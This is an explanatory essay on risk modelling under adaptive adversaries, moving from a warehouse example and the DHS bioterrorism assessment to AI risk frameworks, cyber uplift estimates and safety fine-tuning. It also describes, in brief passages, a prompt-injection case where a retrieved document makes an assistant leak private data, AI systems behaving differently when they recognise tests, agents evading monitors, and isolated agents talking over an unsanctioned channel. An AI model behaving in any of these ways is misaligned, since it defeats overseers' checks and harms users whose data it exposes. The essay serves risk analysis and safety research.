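Suppose a gang is going to break into one of a company's two warehouses. North holds $10 million of goods and South holds $8 million. Without guards, a break-in at either has a 50 percent chance of success, and a successful gang takes everything in the warehouse. For $1.5 million, the company can hire enough guards to cut that chance to 10 percent at one warehouse, or to 30 percent at both. Its security advisers estimate an 80 percent chance that the gang will choose North. The table gives expected losses in millions of dollars, not counting the guards' pay.

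| Guards | If the gang attacks North | If the gang attacks South | With a fixed 80 percent chance of North | If the gang picks the larger expected haul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| North only | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Shared equally | 3 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 3 |

In an event tree that keeps the 80 percent fixed, guarding North saves $3.2 million, more than twice what the guards cost. But a gang that compares the two warehouses will go to South once North is guarded, and the guards will then save only $1 million, less than they cost. Sharing the guards between the warehouses would save $2 million. The tree therefore overstates the benefit of guarding North by a factor of three and leads to the wrong plan.

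The shift is not always complete, because some gangs know about only one warehouse and others give up when they see guards. In those cases, protection saves more than the last column shows.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran into this problem when it applied nuclear-style risk assessment to terrorism. A 2004 presidential directive required an assessment of biological threats every two years, and DHS hired Battelle, a research contractor, to produce the first one. In a briefing that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle's Richard Denning said that transferring event trees from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward".

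The Department of Homeland Security's assessment of biological threats covered 28 agents. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the assessment's event tree, which had 17 stages. At five stages, the authorities might detect or stop the attack. The other 12 represented the attackers' decisions, such as how often to try and what to target. The tree treated all 17 as chance events, with probabilities estimated by experts. For each agent, a program drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' ranges and calculated the expected deaths. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by risk.

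DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. Its committee reported in 2008 that the assessment should not guide decisions until DHS had corrected it. The committee's central objection was that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". For example, if scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than they had thought, the model's estimate of how often attackers would choose it would not change.

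The committee also objected to how DHS reported the results. DHS had scaled the risks of the 28 agents to add up to one and had not published the total. If better detectors and treatment cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the scaled figures would change. DHS replied that its readers in the White House had wanted relative risks. Relative risks are enough to rank the agents, but a government deciding how much to spend on detectors also needs the total.

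One formula in the DHS report was wrong. If attackers who have succeeded once succeed again with probability λ each time until someone stops them, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9, but the report's formula gave 1.25. DHS called this a typographical error and pointed out that it affected every agent's risk equally, so it cancelled out of the relative figures.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

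The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes the committee's alternatives. The simplest keeps most of the event tree but turns each of the attackers' stages into a choice, where the model picks the option with the highest expected damage, as in the last column of the warehouse table. The government's actions remain chance events because the attackers cannot be sure of them. This decision tree assumes that attackers want to do as much damage as possible and know the odds and consequences of each option as well as the defender's analysts do.

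Defender-attacker-defender optimisation also searches for the best defence. Its general form is

min over d { max over a { min over m of L(d, a, m) } }.

The defender first chooses a defence *d*. The attacker sees it and chooses the attack *a* that does the most damage. The defender then limits the loss *L* with a response *m*, using only what the first decision put in place. This response is a recourse decision, as in a two-stage stochastic program, but the planner prepares for the worst attack instead of averaging over scenarios. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California adapted the method from military models in which the United States was the attacker. They had built more than a hundred prototypes by the time of the review.

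Suppose each guard lowers the chance of a successful break-in at either warehouse by the same amount. The best plan then puts 58 percent of the guards at North, which makes the expected haul $2.67 million at both warehouses. Moving a guard from one warehouse to the other would make the first a more attractive target and raise the expected loss.

This model assumes that the attacker sees the defence, calculates perfectly and values exactly what the defender fears to lose. If the attacker makes mistakes or wants something else, the loss will be no higher than the model predicts, as long as the planner has listed every possible attack. The drawback, as in robust optimisation, is that the defender may spend heavily to stop an attack that nobody would attempt.

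Secrecy can also change the best plan. If the company could hide all its guards inside North, the gang would still go there, and the expected loss would fall to $1 million. The committee noted that secrecy is worth the effort only if seeing the defence would have changed which attack looked best to the attacker.

The committee's remaining proposal used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another. Damage estimates are uncertain, so the program samples many possible sets of them, solves the game for each set and counts how often each choice is best. An attack that is almost as damaging as the worst one therefore stays in the analysis, whereas a model using only average damage might drop it.

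Adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, extends this uncertainty to the opponent's reasoning. The analyst models the attacker's decision and assigns probabilities to what the defender does not know, such as the attacker's aims, beliefs and information. A program then draws many possible attackers and calculates what each would do against a given defence. The analyst uses the share that choose a target as the probability of an attack on it, and the program recalculates that share for every defence.

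Suppose the warehouse company thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the gang will notice the guards, and that a gang that does not notice them will go to North. Guarding only North then has an expected loss of

0.7 × $4 million + 0.3 × $1 million = $3.1 million,

so the 58 percent split, at $2.67 million, is better. If the chance of noticing is only 40 percent, guarding North alone has an expected loss of $2.2 million and becomes the better plan. The two are equal at about 56 percent.

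Adversarial risk analysis requires the analyst to describe some rule that the attacker follows, though the attacker need not be all-knowing or even fully rational. The probabilities about the attacker's thinking still come mostly from experts. The reasoning can also regress indefinitely, because the attacker may be trying to predict the defender, who is trying to predict the attacker. In practice the analyst has to stop after a step or two and make a simple assumption about the next one.

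### Can experts allow for the attacker's response?

DHS (2008) disputed most of the review. Its main defence was that the experts had already considered the attackers' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. One member of the committee had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. However, DHS described the experts as intelligence analysts, while the committee found that most of them worked for Battelle.

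DHS also argued that the proposed models assumed that attackers know too much. Even the US government, after a decade of work on consequence models, could not always predict the damage an attack would do. Attackers act on the damage they expect, and DHS doubted that anybody had data on those expectations. This is a good objection to a decision tree with an all-knowing attacker, but a weaker one to adversarial risk analysis, which allows for attackers who misjudge the damage.

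An outside poll of seven prominent risk analysts supported DHS. Five agreed that event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement them with other methods, not replace them. But the analysts were answering a general question and did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so the poll did not show that DHS had used event trees well.

The defence works best for a fixed set of safeguards. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who ran the poll, argued that experts can estimate the attack probabilities under current defences and estimate them again when the defences change. Once the company has put guards at North, for instance, its advisers might give South a 90 percent chance of being the target. The expected loss would then be $3.7 million, close to the $4 million for a gang that always picks the larger haul. Experts can easily repeat their estimates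 for two or three plans, but a government deciding whether to adopt each of 30 measures has more than a billion combinations, too many for any panel to assess. To search among them, the government needs a model of how attackers respond.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that estimating which attack is most likely can change which one the attacker chooses. In one of the paper's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The third then becomes the most likely. A less confident attacker might copy the experts' first choice, so even a random ranking could be self-fulfilling.

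Keeping the estimates secret prevents this, but attackers can still learn things that the defender does not know. Suppose that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that it would not and the attacker switches to A. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The better defense changes even though the defender's probabilities were correct, because the attacker acts on more information.

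By Brown and Cox's own figures, an attacker who can investigate both attacks succeeds 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one who has to guess, because the informed attacker never tries an attack that would fail. These figures do not support their further claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both. They reason that 28 percent of the time the attacker will find that neither attack would work and give up.

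Past attack records can mislead in a related way, because the success rate of an attack type depends partly on the skill of the attackers who chose it. In another invented example, 46 percent of type A attacks and only 11 percent of type B attacks have succeeded, but skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks and unskilled attackers nearly all of the B attacks. Within each skill group, B succeeded about twice as often as A. A defender who relied on the overall rates would guard against A, and if that pushed attackers to B, more attacks would succeed.

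DHS kept the assessment and, in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, promised to adopt the recommendations it considered substantiated. The 2008 edition added indirect economic losses and harm to agriculture and the environment, but still reported relative risks. DHS planned to study other models of attackers starting in the 2009 fiscal year.

Few of the department's planners used the results directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 such assessments. GAO found that the assessments had directly shaped two of the department's 12 response plans. Officials said the assessments had indirectly informed another seven, but had no documents to show how. For two of the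 remaining three plans, officials had not known that the assessments existed.

GAO recommended written rules on when to use the assessments, and DHS agreed. But in 2016 DHS put the rules on indefinite hold while it worked on a tool to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce the risk. The tool was closer to what the committee had wanted, a model for choosing defences rather than ranking threats. GAO later reported that the bioterrorism assessment was continuing, with new laboratory data on eight agents since 2010.

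### Two kinds of adaptation in AI

AI developers face the warehouse problem when people try to misuse a system. When the system refuses a request, the user can reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or try another company's model. A developer who counts every refusal as a prevented harm makes the same mistake as a company that expects the gang to keep attacking North. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. That assumption is a problem for models of AI-enabled cyber attacks, because the attackers' tools can improve faster than analysts revise the probabilities.

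The AI system itself can also adapt, by acting differently when it recognises a test. This does not require hostile intent. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and turned up the pollution controls. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.3 percent, but only if the system behaves the same way in use. If it can tell tests from real use, the bound applies only to situations it takes for tests, and a developer would learn little from more tests of the same kind about whether the system is safe to release.

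## How have these methods been applied to risks from AI?

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early fault tree for AI risk in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. It concerns an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more capable than people. The tree shows how combinations of events, within the AI system and in how people develop and manage it, could lead to catastrophe, and it includes points where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum offered it as a foundation for later estimates.

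Researchers have since applied these methods to harms for which some evidence exists, especially cyber attacks. Some try to cover many risks roughly, while others study a few in detail.

### Rough estimates for many risks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take the broad approach. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their framework, PRA for AI, comes with a spreadsheet that guides an assessor through the assessment.

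A nuclear analyst can start from a list of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable list of parts. The framework therefore starts from four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about particular fields, such as biology or computer security.
- Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet.
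- Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm.

Each category divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards. The assessor takes one characteristic at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and considers what harm becomes possible. Hazards can arise from what the system does well, what it does badly, or a combination of the two. For example, a system that plans well but misunderstands safety rules could carry out a dangerous plan efficiently.

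The assessor then traces how each hazard could cause harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant answers questions using a collection of documents. Somebody adds a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider.

Finally, the assessor puts each scenario into a band for severity and a band for likelihood. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, over a stated period such as one or five years. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. To estimate the likelihood, the assessor can split a scenario into steps:

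P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.04, the result is 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Probability bands avoid false precision, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the assessor knows only that each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000.

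The framework's report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group. This prevents a serious risk from being hidden by an average, but it makes ten moderate risks look no worse than one. A second output gives the number of scenarios in each band, which shows the difference.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe the spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing. They report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but no test of whether separate teams would give the same AI system similar ratings.

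### Estimating the cost of AI-enabled cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has applied the methods to a narrower problem in much more detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI increases the damage from cyber attacks, an increase they call uplift. For each kind of attack,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

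Suppose that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20 percent, the attempts per group by 10 percent, the success rate from 5 to 7 percent and the damage per success by 10 percent, these fairly small changes together double the expected damage to about $102 million a year.

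The study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The researchers divided each attack into at most 14 broad steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, as on a single path through an event tree.

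The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or repair. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. Experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

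Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in the elicitation, which followed the IDEA protocol. These nine covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which were instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different kinds of security specialist.

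A Monte Carlo program combined the estimates. In each run it picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This kept each expert's answers together, since an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect more of them to succeed.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. A system that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. The largest increase from existing systems was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to gather information about people and write personalised emails. Sometimes the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and sometimes from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

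The figure of seven out of nine is less informative than it looks because the researchers selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people, so the phishing result relies on extrapolation from hacking tasks.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that existing tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can by itself lower an average. For example, suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but occasionally costs far more, making the average $2 million. A simulated expert who keeps the best guess of $1 million but puts a narrow, symmetrical range around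 it will halve the average, even if AI has changed nothing.

The model also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities without interference from its safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. But experts may give too little weight to rare, extremely costly attacks when they estimate an average, which would lower the estimates.

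Murray and colleagues therefore advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first. These comparisons still depend heavily on simulated experts, and the researchers could compare the simulated experts' answers with a human panel's in only one scenario.

The results are also out of date. The best existing systems in the study solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. In December 2026, 14 months later, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds that models anyone can download and modify trail these leading models by six to seven months. Attackers can therefore now run models that are better at hacking than the best of October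 2025, without a developer's safeguards. The study's estimates for a system that solves every benchmark task are probably closer to the present than its estimates for the systems of 2025.

Another way to measure uplift is by cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues that draws on more than 12,000 real incidents. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for steps that use at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then measured how much cheaper AI makes them. Cost may be easier to measure than probability, but someone still has to estimate how many more attacks a lower cost will cause.

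### Can AI models replace human experts?

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so if a simulated expert put the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage each 70 percent below a human expert's figures, the total would be 97 percent lower. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

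This does not show which group was right, and both gave some odd answers. One human expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though that system could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody had observed such a system, but the simulated experts showed no clear pattern.

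There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are in question. A more capable model might recognise what its estimates are for and bias them. Jackson and colleagues raise these concerns in a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop of 22 specialists. People who developed PRA for AI, the SaferAI study and a third approach based on Bayesian networks helped write the paper, so the criticisms come from supporters of risk modelling.

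Supporters of simulated experts reply that very few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and that a model only has to match these people to be useful. This is a good reason to use simulated experts to decide which of several thousand estimates most need a person's attention. It is a weaker reason to use them to show that an AI system is safe, because the simulated experts gave much lower estimates of risk than people did in the only scenario where the study compared the two.

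### Thresholds and Bayesian networks

AI companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyber attacks and found that they generally contain no probabilities. Many use vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift" for attackers in Microsoft's framework. A few contain numbers, such as a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs (Magic) or the discovery of flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find (Meta). OpenAI proposed a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity but later removed it.

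Many frameworks also compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with a world without AI. If five successive models each increased the damage from attacks by 20 percent, a company might accept each increase as small, although together they would multiply the damage by 2.5.

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network and expressing thresholds as such probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the rest.

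Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model could carry out a certain kind of attack by itself. If it could, the chance that such attacks would cause more than $1 billion of damage in a year is 10 percent. Otherwise it is 2 percent. The overall chance is then

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

The company then gives the model a test that a capable model passes 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 66 percent and the chance of $1 billion in damage to 7.3 percent. If it fails, the two chances fall to 5 percent and 2.4 percent. The chance of damage would therefore exceed a risk threshold of 5 percent if the model passed, but not if it failed.

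The SaferAI researchers also drew their scenarios as simple Bayesian networks, in which each step of an attack depends only on the step before and on a benchmark score. These networks are enough to calculate the total damage but not, for example, how success at a late step changes the probability of an earlier one. The networks that Jackson and colleagues have in mind would also include defences and could combine many kinds of evidence, such as test results and reports of real attacks.

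Larger Bayesian networks need many more estimates. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 conditional probabilities, far more than a small panel of experts could supply. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they do not directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

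### Loss of control and shared failures

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is harder to model than cyber attacks. It has no historical record and, according to the workshop paper, no catalogue of steps comparable to MITRE ATT&CK. Analysts can still diagram the scenarios, and Touzet and colleagues include bow-tie diagrams among the methods they adapt to AI.

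In a simple bow-tie with invented numbers, the central event is that an AI agent starts doing something its developer has forbidden. Three barriers stand between this event and serious harm: an AI monitor that checks the agent's actions, a second copy of the monitor, and a person who can shut the agent down. If each barrier independently fails 10 percent of the time, all three fail once in 1,000 cases.

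But the two monitors are copies of the same model and may have the same blind spots. If half of each monitor's failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor model for common-cause failures gives

P(both monitors fail) = 0.05² + 0.05 = 0.0525.

All three barriers then fail about once in 190 cases. If the person acts only when a monitor raises an alarm, the person does nothing when both monitors fail, and the agent gets through about once in 19 cases. That is more than 50 times as often as in the original calculation.

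The evaluation group METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). A risk model should therefore not treat failures in copies of an AI system as independent.

The 10 percent figures would also be hard to establish. A developer can stage forbidden actions and count how many a monitor misses, but that count does not measure how many it would miss if the agent were trying to avoid that particular monitor.

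An AI system's abilities tend to rise and fall together too. Suppose that an attack has three steps, and that a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model completes each step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. Each step then has an average probability of 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a 12.5 percent chance of success. The correct figure is

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%,

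almost three times as high.

The SaferAI study allows for some of this by linking the steps to benchmark scores and by taking all the factors in a run from the same expert. A model could also represent each connection directly, but the number of connections grows quickly, from ten pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Each connection needs its own estimate, and the workshop paper warns that errors in these estimates can outweigh the benefit of including the connections. The paper gives this as a reason to keep models small.

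### Incomplete lists and unverified estimates

Traditional risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system could fail. The workshop paper, citing the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, argues that this assumption fits AI poorly. Language models work in open-ended settings, their errors can be hard to spot, and nobody can fully inspect how they reach a decision. A list of hazards like the one in PRA for AI can help assessors think of more scenarios, but it cannot show that they have thought of all the important ones.

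The workshop's participants therefore suggested treating many of the estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound above the threshold is enough to justify not releasing an AI system, but one below the threshold does not justify release, because scenarios missing from the estimate could take the total over it.

Analysts also have no AI catastrophes to compare their estimates with, and few good records of near misses. Ordinary cyber attacks are far more common, but incident databases often do not record whether the attackers used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely. As more attackers adopt AI, it will become harder to find a baseline of attacks made without it.

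Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI system and compare their success at a task with that of people without access. If the risk model predicts that AI doubles the novices' success rate and the study finds no difference, the model needs correcting. But such studies are expensive and cannot test what a future system would do.

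Analysts can also vary the inputs to see whether the most important factors stay the same, although a model that omits an important scenario can still give stable results.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that numbers make a prediction easier to refute. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from attacks tenfold and no increase follows, analysts have a clear reason to review the model. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is harder to disprove. Even a numerical prediction can be hard to judge, though, because better defences could explain why the damage did not increase.

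The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the models all rank three safeguards in the same order, a developer can use the ranking even if they disagree about the total risk. But forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted past weather well, and AI risk models have no such record. Agreement between AI risk models is also weaker evidence if they rely on the same few experts or the same language model.

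### What laws require and what developers publish

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate the size of systemic risks as well as model them, using "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, and the workshop paper finds no consensus on what they are.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish their assessments. The workshop paper summarises the law as defining a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition sets no probability threshold, so a developer that calculated a probability would still have to decide whether it was too high. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical safety incidents.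 It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither law prescribes event trees or any other risk modelling method.

Developers have published few estimates of this kind. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stopped at measuring capabilities. In September 2026, the workshop paper described companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a risk estimate as evidence, but its main purpose is to support a conclusion rather than to calculate the probability of every important scenario.

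Companies have some reasons not to publish detailed models. A precise description of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker, and a company that describes a danger before it has a remedy could face lawsuits. The workshop's participants suggested publishing general findings while sharing the details only with trusted technical bodies, and legally protecting companies that disclose risks in good faith. They also wanted independent organisations to check the models, and warned that an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to.

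Touzet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with a risk threshold. They reviewed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against the most unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet give strong guarantees of this kind, because a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a design that engineers can check part by part.

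## Can limits on rare harms be built into AI training?

Developers can try to reduce the risk from an AI system by adding a limit on rare harms to its training. Two methods from September 2026 do this for language models, one with a chance constraint and the other with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

### What an average hides

Safety training often limits only average harm. In Safe RLHF, for example, one model scores answers for helpfulness and another scores them for harm, and training maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that limiting the average is often inadequate when rare, severe harms matter.

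Suppose a developer retrains a model and compares its answers to 1,000 prompts before and after. If 50 answers worsen by 2 units on some scale of harm and the rest do not change, the average worsens by 0.1. It would also worsen by 0.1 if every answer worsened by 0.1, which might not matter. If the 50 answers worsen by 2 units but the other 950 improve by 0.1 each, the average worsens by only 0.005.

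In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this gap in simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each run had a safety budget of 25 cost units. On one task, a standard training method averaged 19 units, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total cost. None of the five standard methods they tested kept the worst tenth within the budget.

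### Limiting the share of answers that get worse

Companies often adapt a finished model to a new task by training it further on examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new examples are harmless. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to prevent this.

Their method needs a set of safety examples, each consisting of a prompt and a safe answer. The worsening on example *i* is

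Δᵢ = log(probability of the safe answer before fine-tuning) − log(probability after).

If Δᵢ is 0.1, the safe answer has become about 10 percent less likely. If it is 2, the answer has become about seven times less likely. The constraint limits the share of the *n* examples that worsen by more than a threshold τ:

(number of examples with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ ε.

In the main experiments τ is 0.1 and ε is 5 percent.

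Training works by making many small changes to the model's weights, and it needs to know whether each change brings the model closer to the limit. A yes-or-no count does not provide this, because it stays the same until an example crosses the threshold. The method therefore replaces each yes or no with

max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), where β = 10.

This value is never smaller than the yes-or-no value, so if its average is at most 5 percent, then at most 5 percent of examples exceed the threshold. An unchanged example contributes 0, one that worsens by 0.05 contributes 0.5, and one that worsens by 2 contributes 20.

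The smooth bound is much stricter than the original constraint. If every example worsened by 0.01, none would be near the threshold, but the bound's expression would average 0.1, twice the limit. With these settings, the expression simplifies to 10Δᵢ for examples that worsen and zero for the rest. The method therefore limits the average worsening to 0.005 units, and improvements on other examples cannot offset it. This is still a limit on an average, but it is strict enough to guarantee that no more than 5 percent of the examples cross the threshold.

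At each training step, the program first works out the ordinary change that would improve performance on the new task. If that change would keep the model within the limit, the program applies it. Otherwise, it first makes the smallest correction to the change that would bring the model within the limit. Suppose a model had only two weights, had already reached the limit, and became less safe only when the second weight increased. If the ordinary change would add 3 to the first weight and 1 to the second, the corrected change would add 3 to the first and leave the second unchanged.

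The guarantee requires the program to check every safety example at each step, but it checks only a random ten to save time. If 5 percent of the examples had become much worse, a batch of ten would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to allow for such errors.

### How well the chance constraint worked

Entesari and Fazlyab tested three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The three fine-tuning tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative, sorting news by topic and solving school maths problems. They compared the method with seven other defences and with no defence. Each fine-tuned model then answered 700 harmful prompts that were not in its training data, and a separate AI classifier flagged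 the harmful answers.

On the two sorting tasks, the method kept the share of flagged answers at or slightly below its level before fine-tuning. For the smallest model, the share was 34 percent, compared with about 55 percent with no defence. Accuracy was at most about five percentage points lower than with no defence.

The trade-off was harder on the maths task. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of harmful prompts that produced a flagged answer, then the share of maths problems the model solved. SafeLoRA, a rival method, edits the model after fine-tuning to remove changes that conflict with its safety training.

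| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Chance constraint | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% | 35.8% / 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |

The chance constraint prevented nearly all of the extra harm and still let the models learn some maths, which SafeLoRA mostly did not. But the smallest model solved fewer than half as many problems as it did with no defence. The models were also far from safe to begin with, and the method only limits how much worse they become. A model that gives harmful answers to 79 percent of harmful prompts can satisfy the constraint by staying at 79 percent.

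Entesari and Fazlyab write that their chance-constraint method consistently outperforms the others, but it had the lowest share of flagged answers in only four of the nine combinations of model and task. Its results were weaker still for the answers the classifier rated most likely to be harmful. For the two Qwen models, they reported the 90th percentile of the estimated probability of harm, which was lower with SafeLoRA than with the chance constraint in all six cases. For the larger Qwen model, the chance constraint left the flagged share almost unchanged, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task.

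The method may succeed more because it is strict than because it focuses on rare failures. One run used β = 1, which makes the bound even stricter but more like an ordinary average. The flagged share and the 90th and 99th percentiles were all slightly lower in that run than with β = 10. The results tables also omit the number of safety examples that crossed the threshold, so readers cannot tell from them whether the models stayed within the 5 percent limit.

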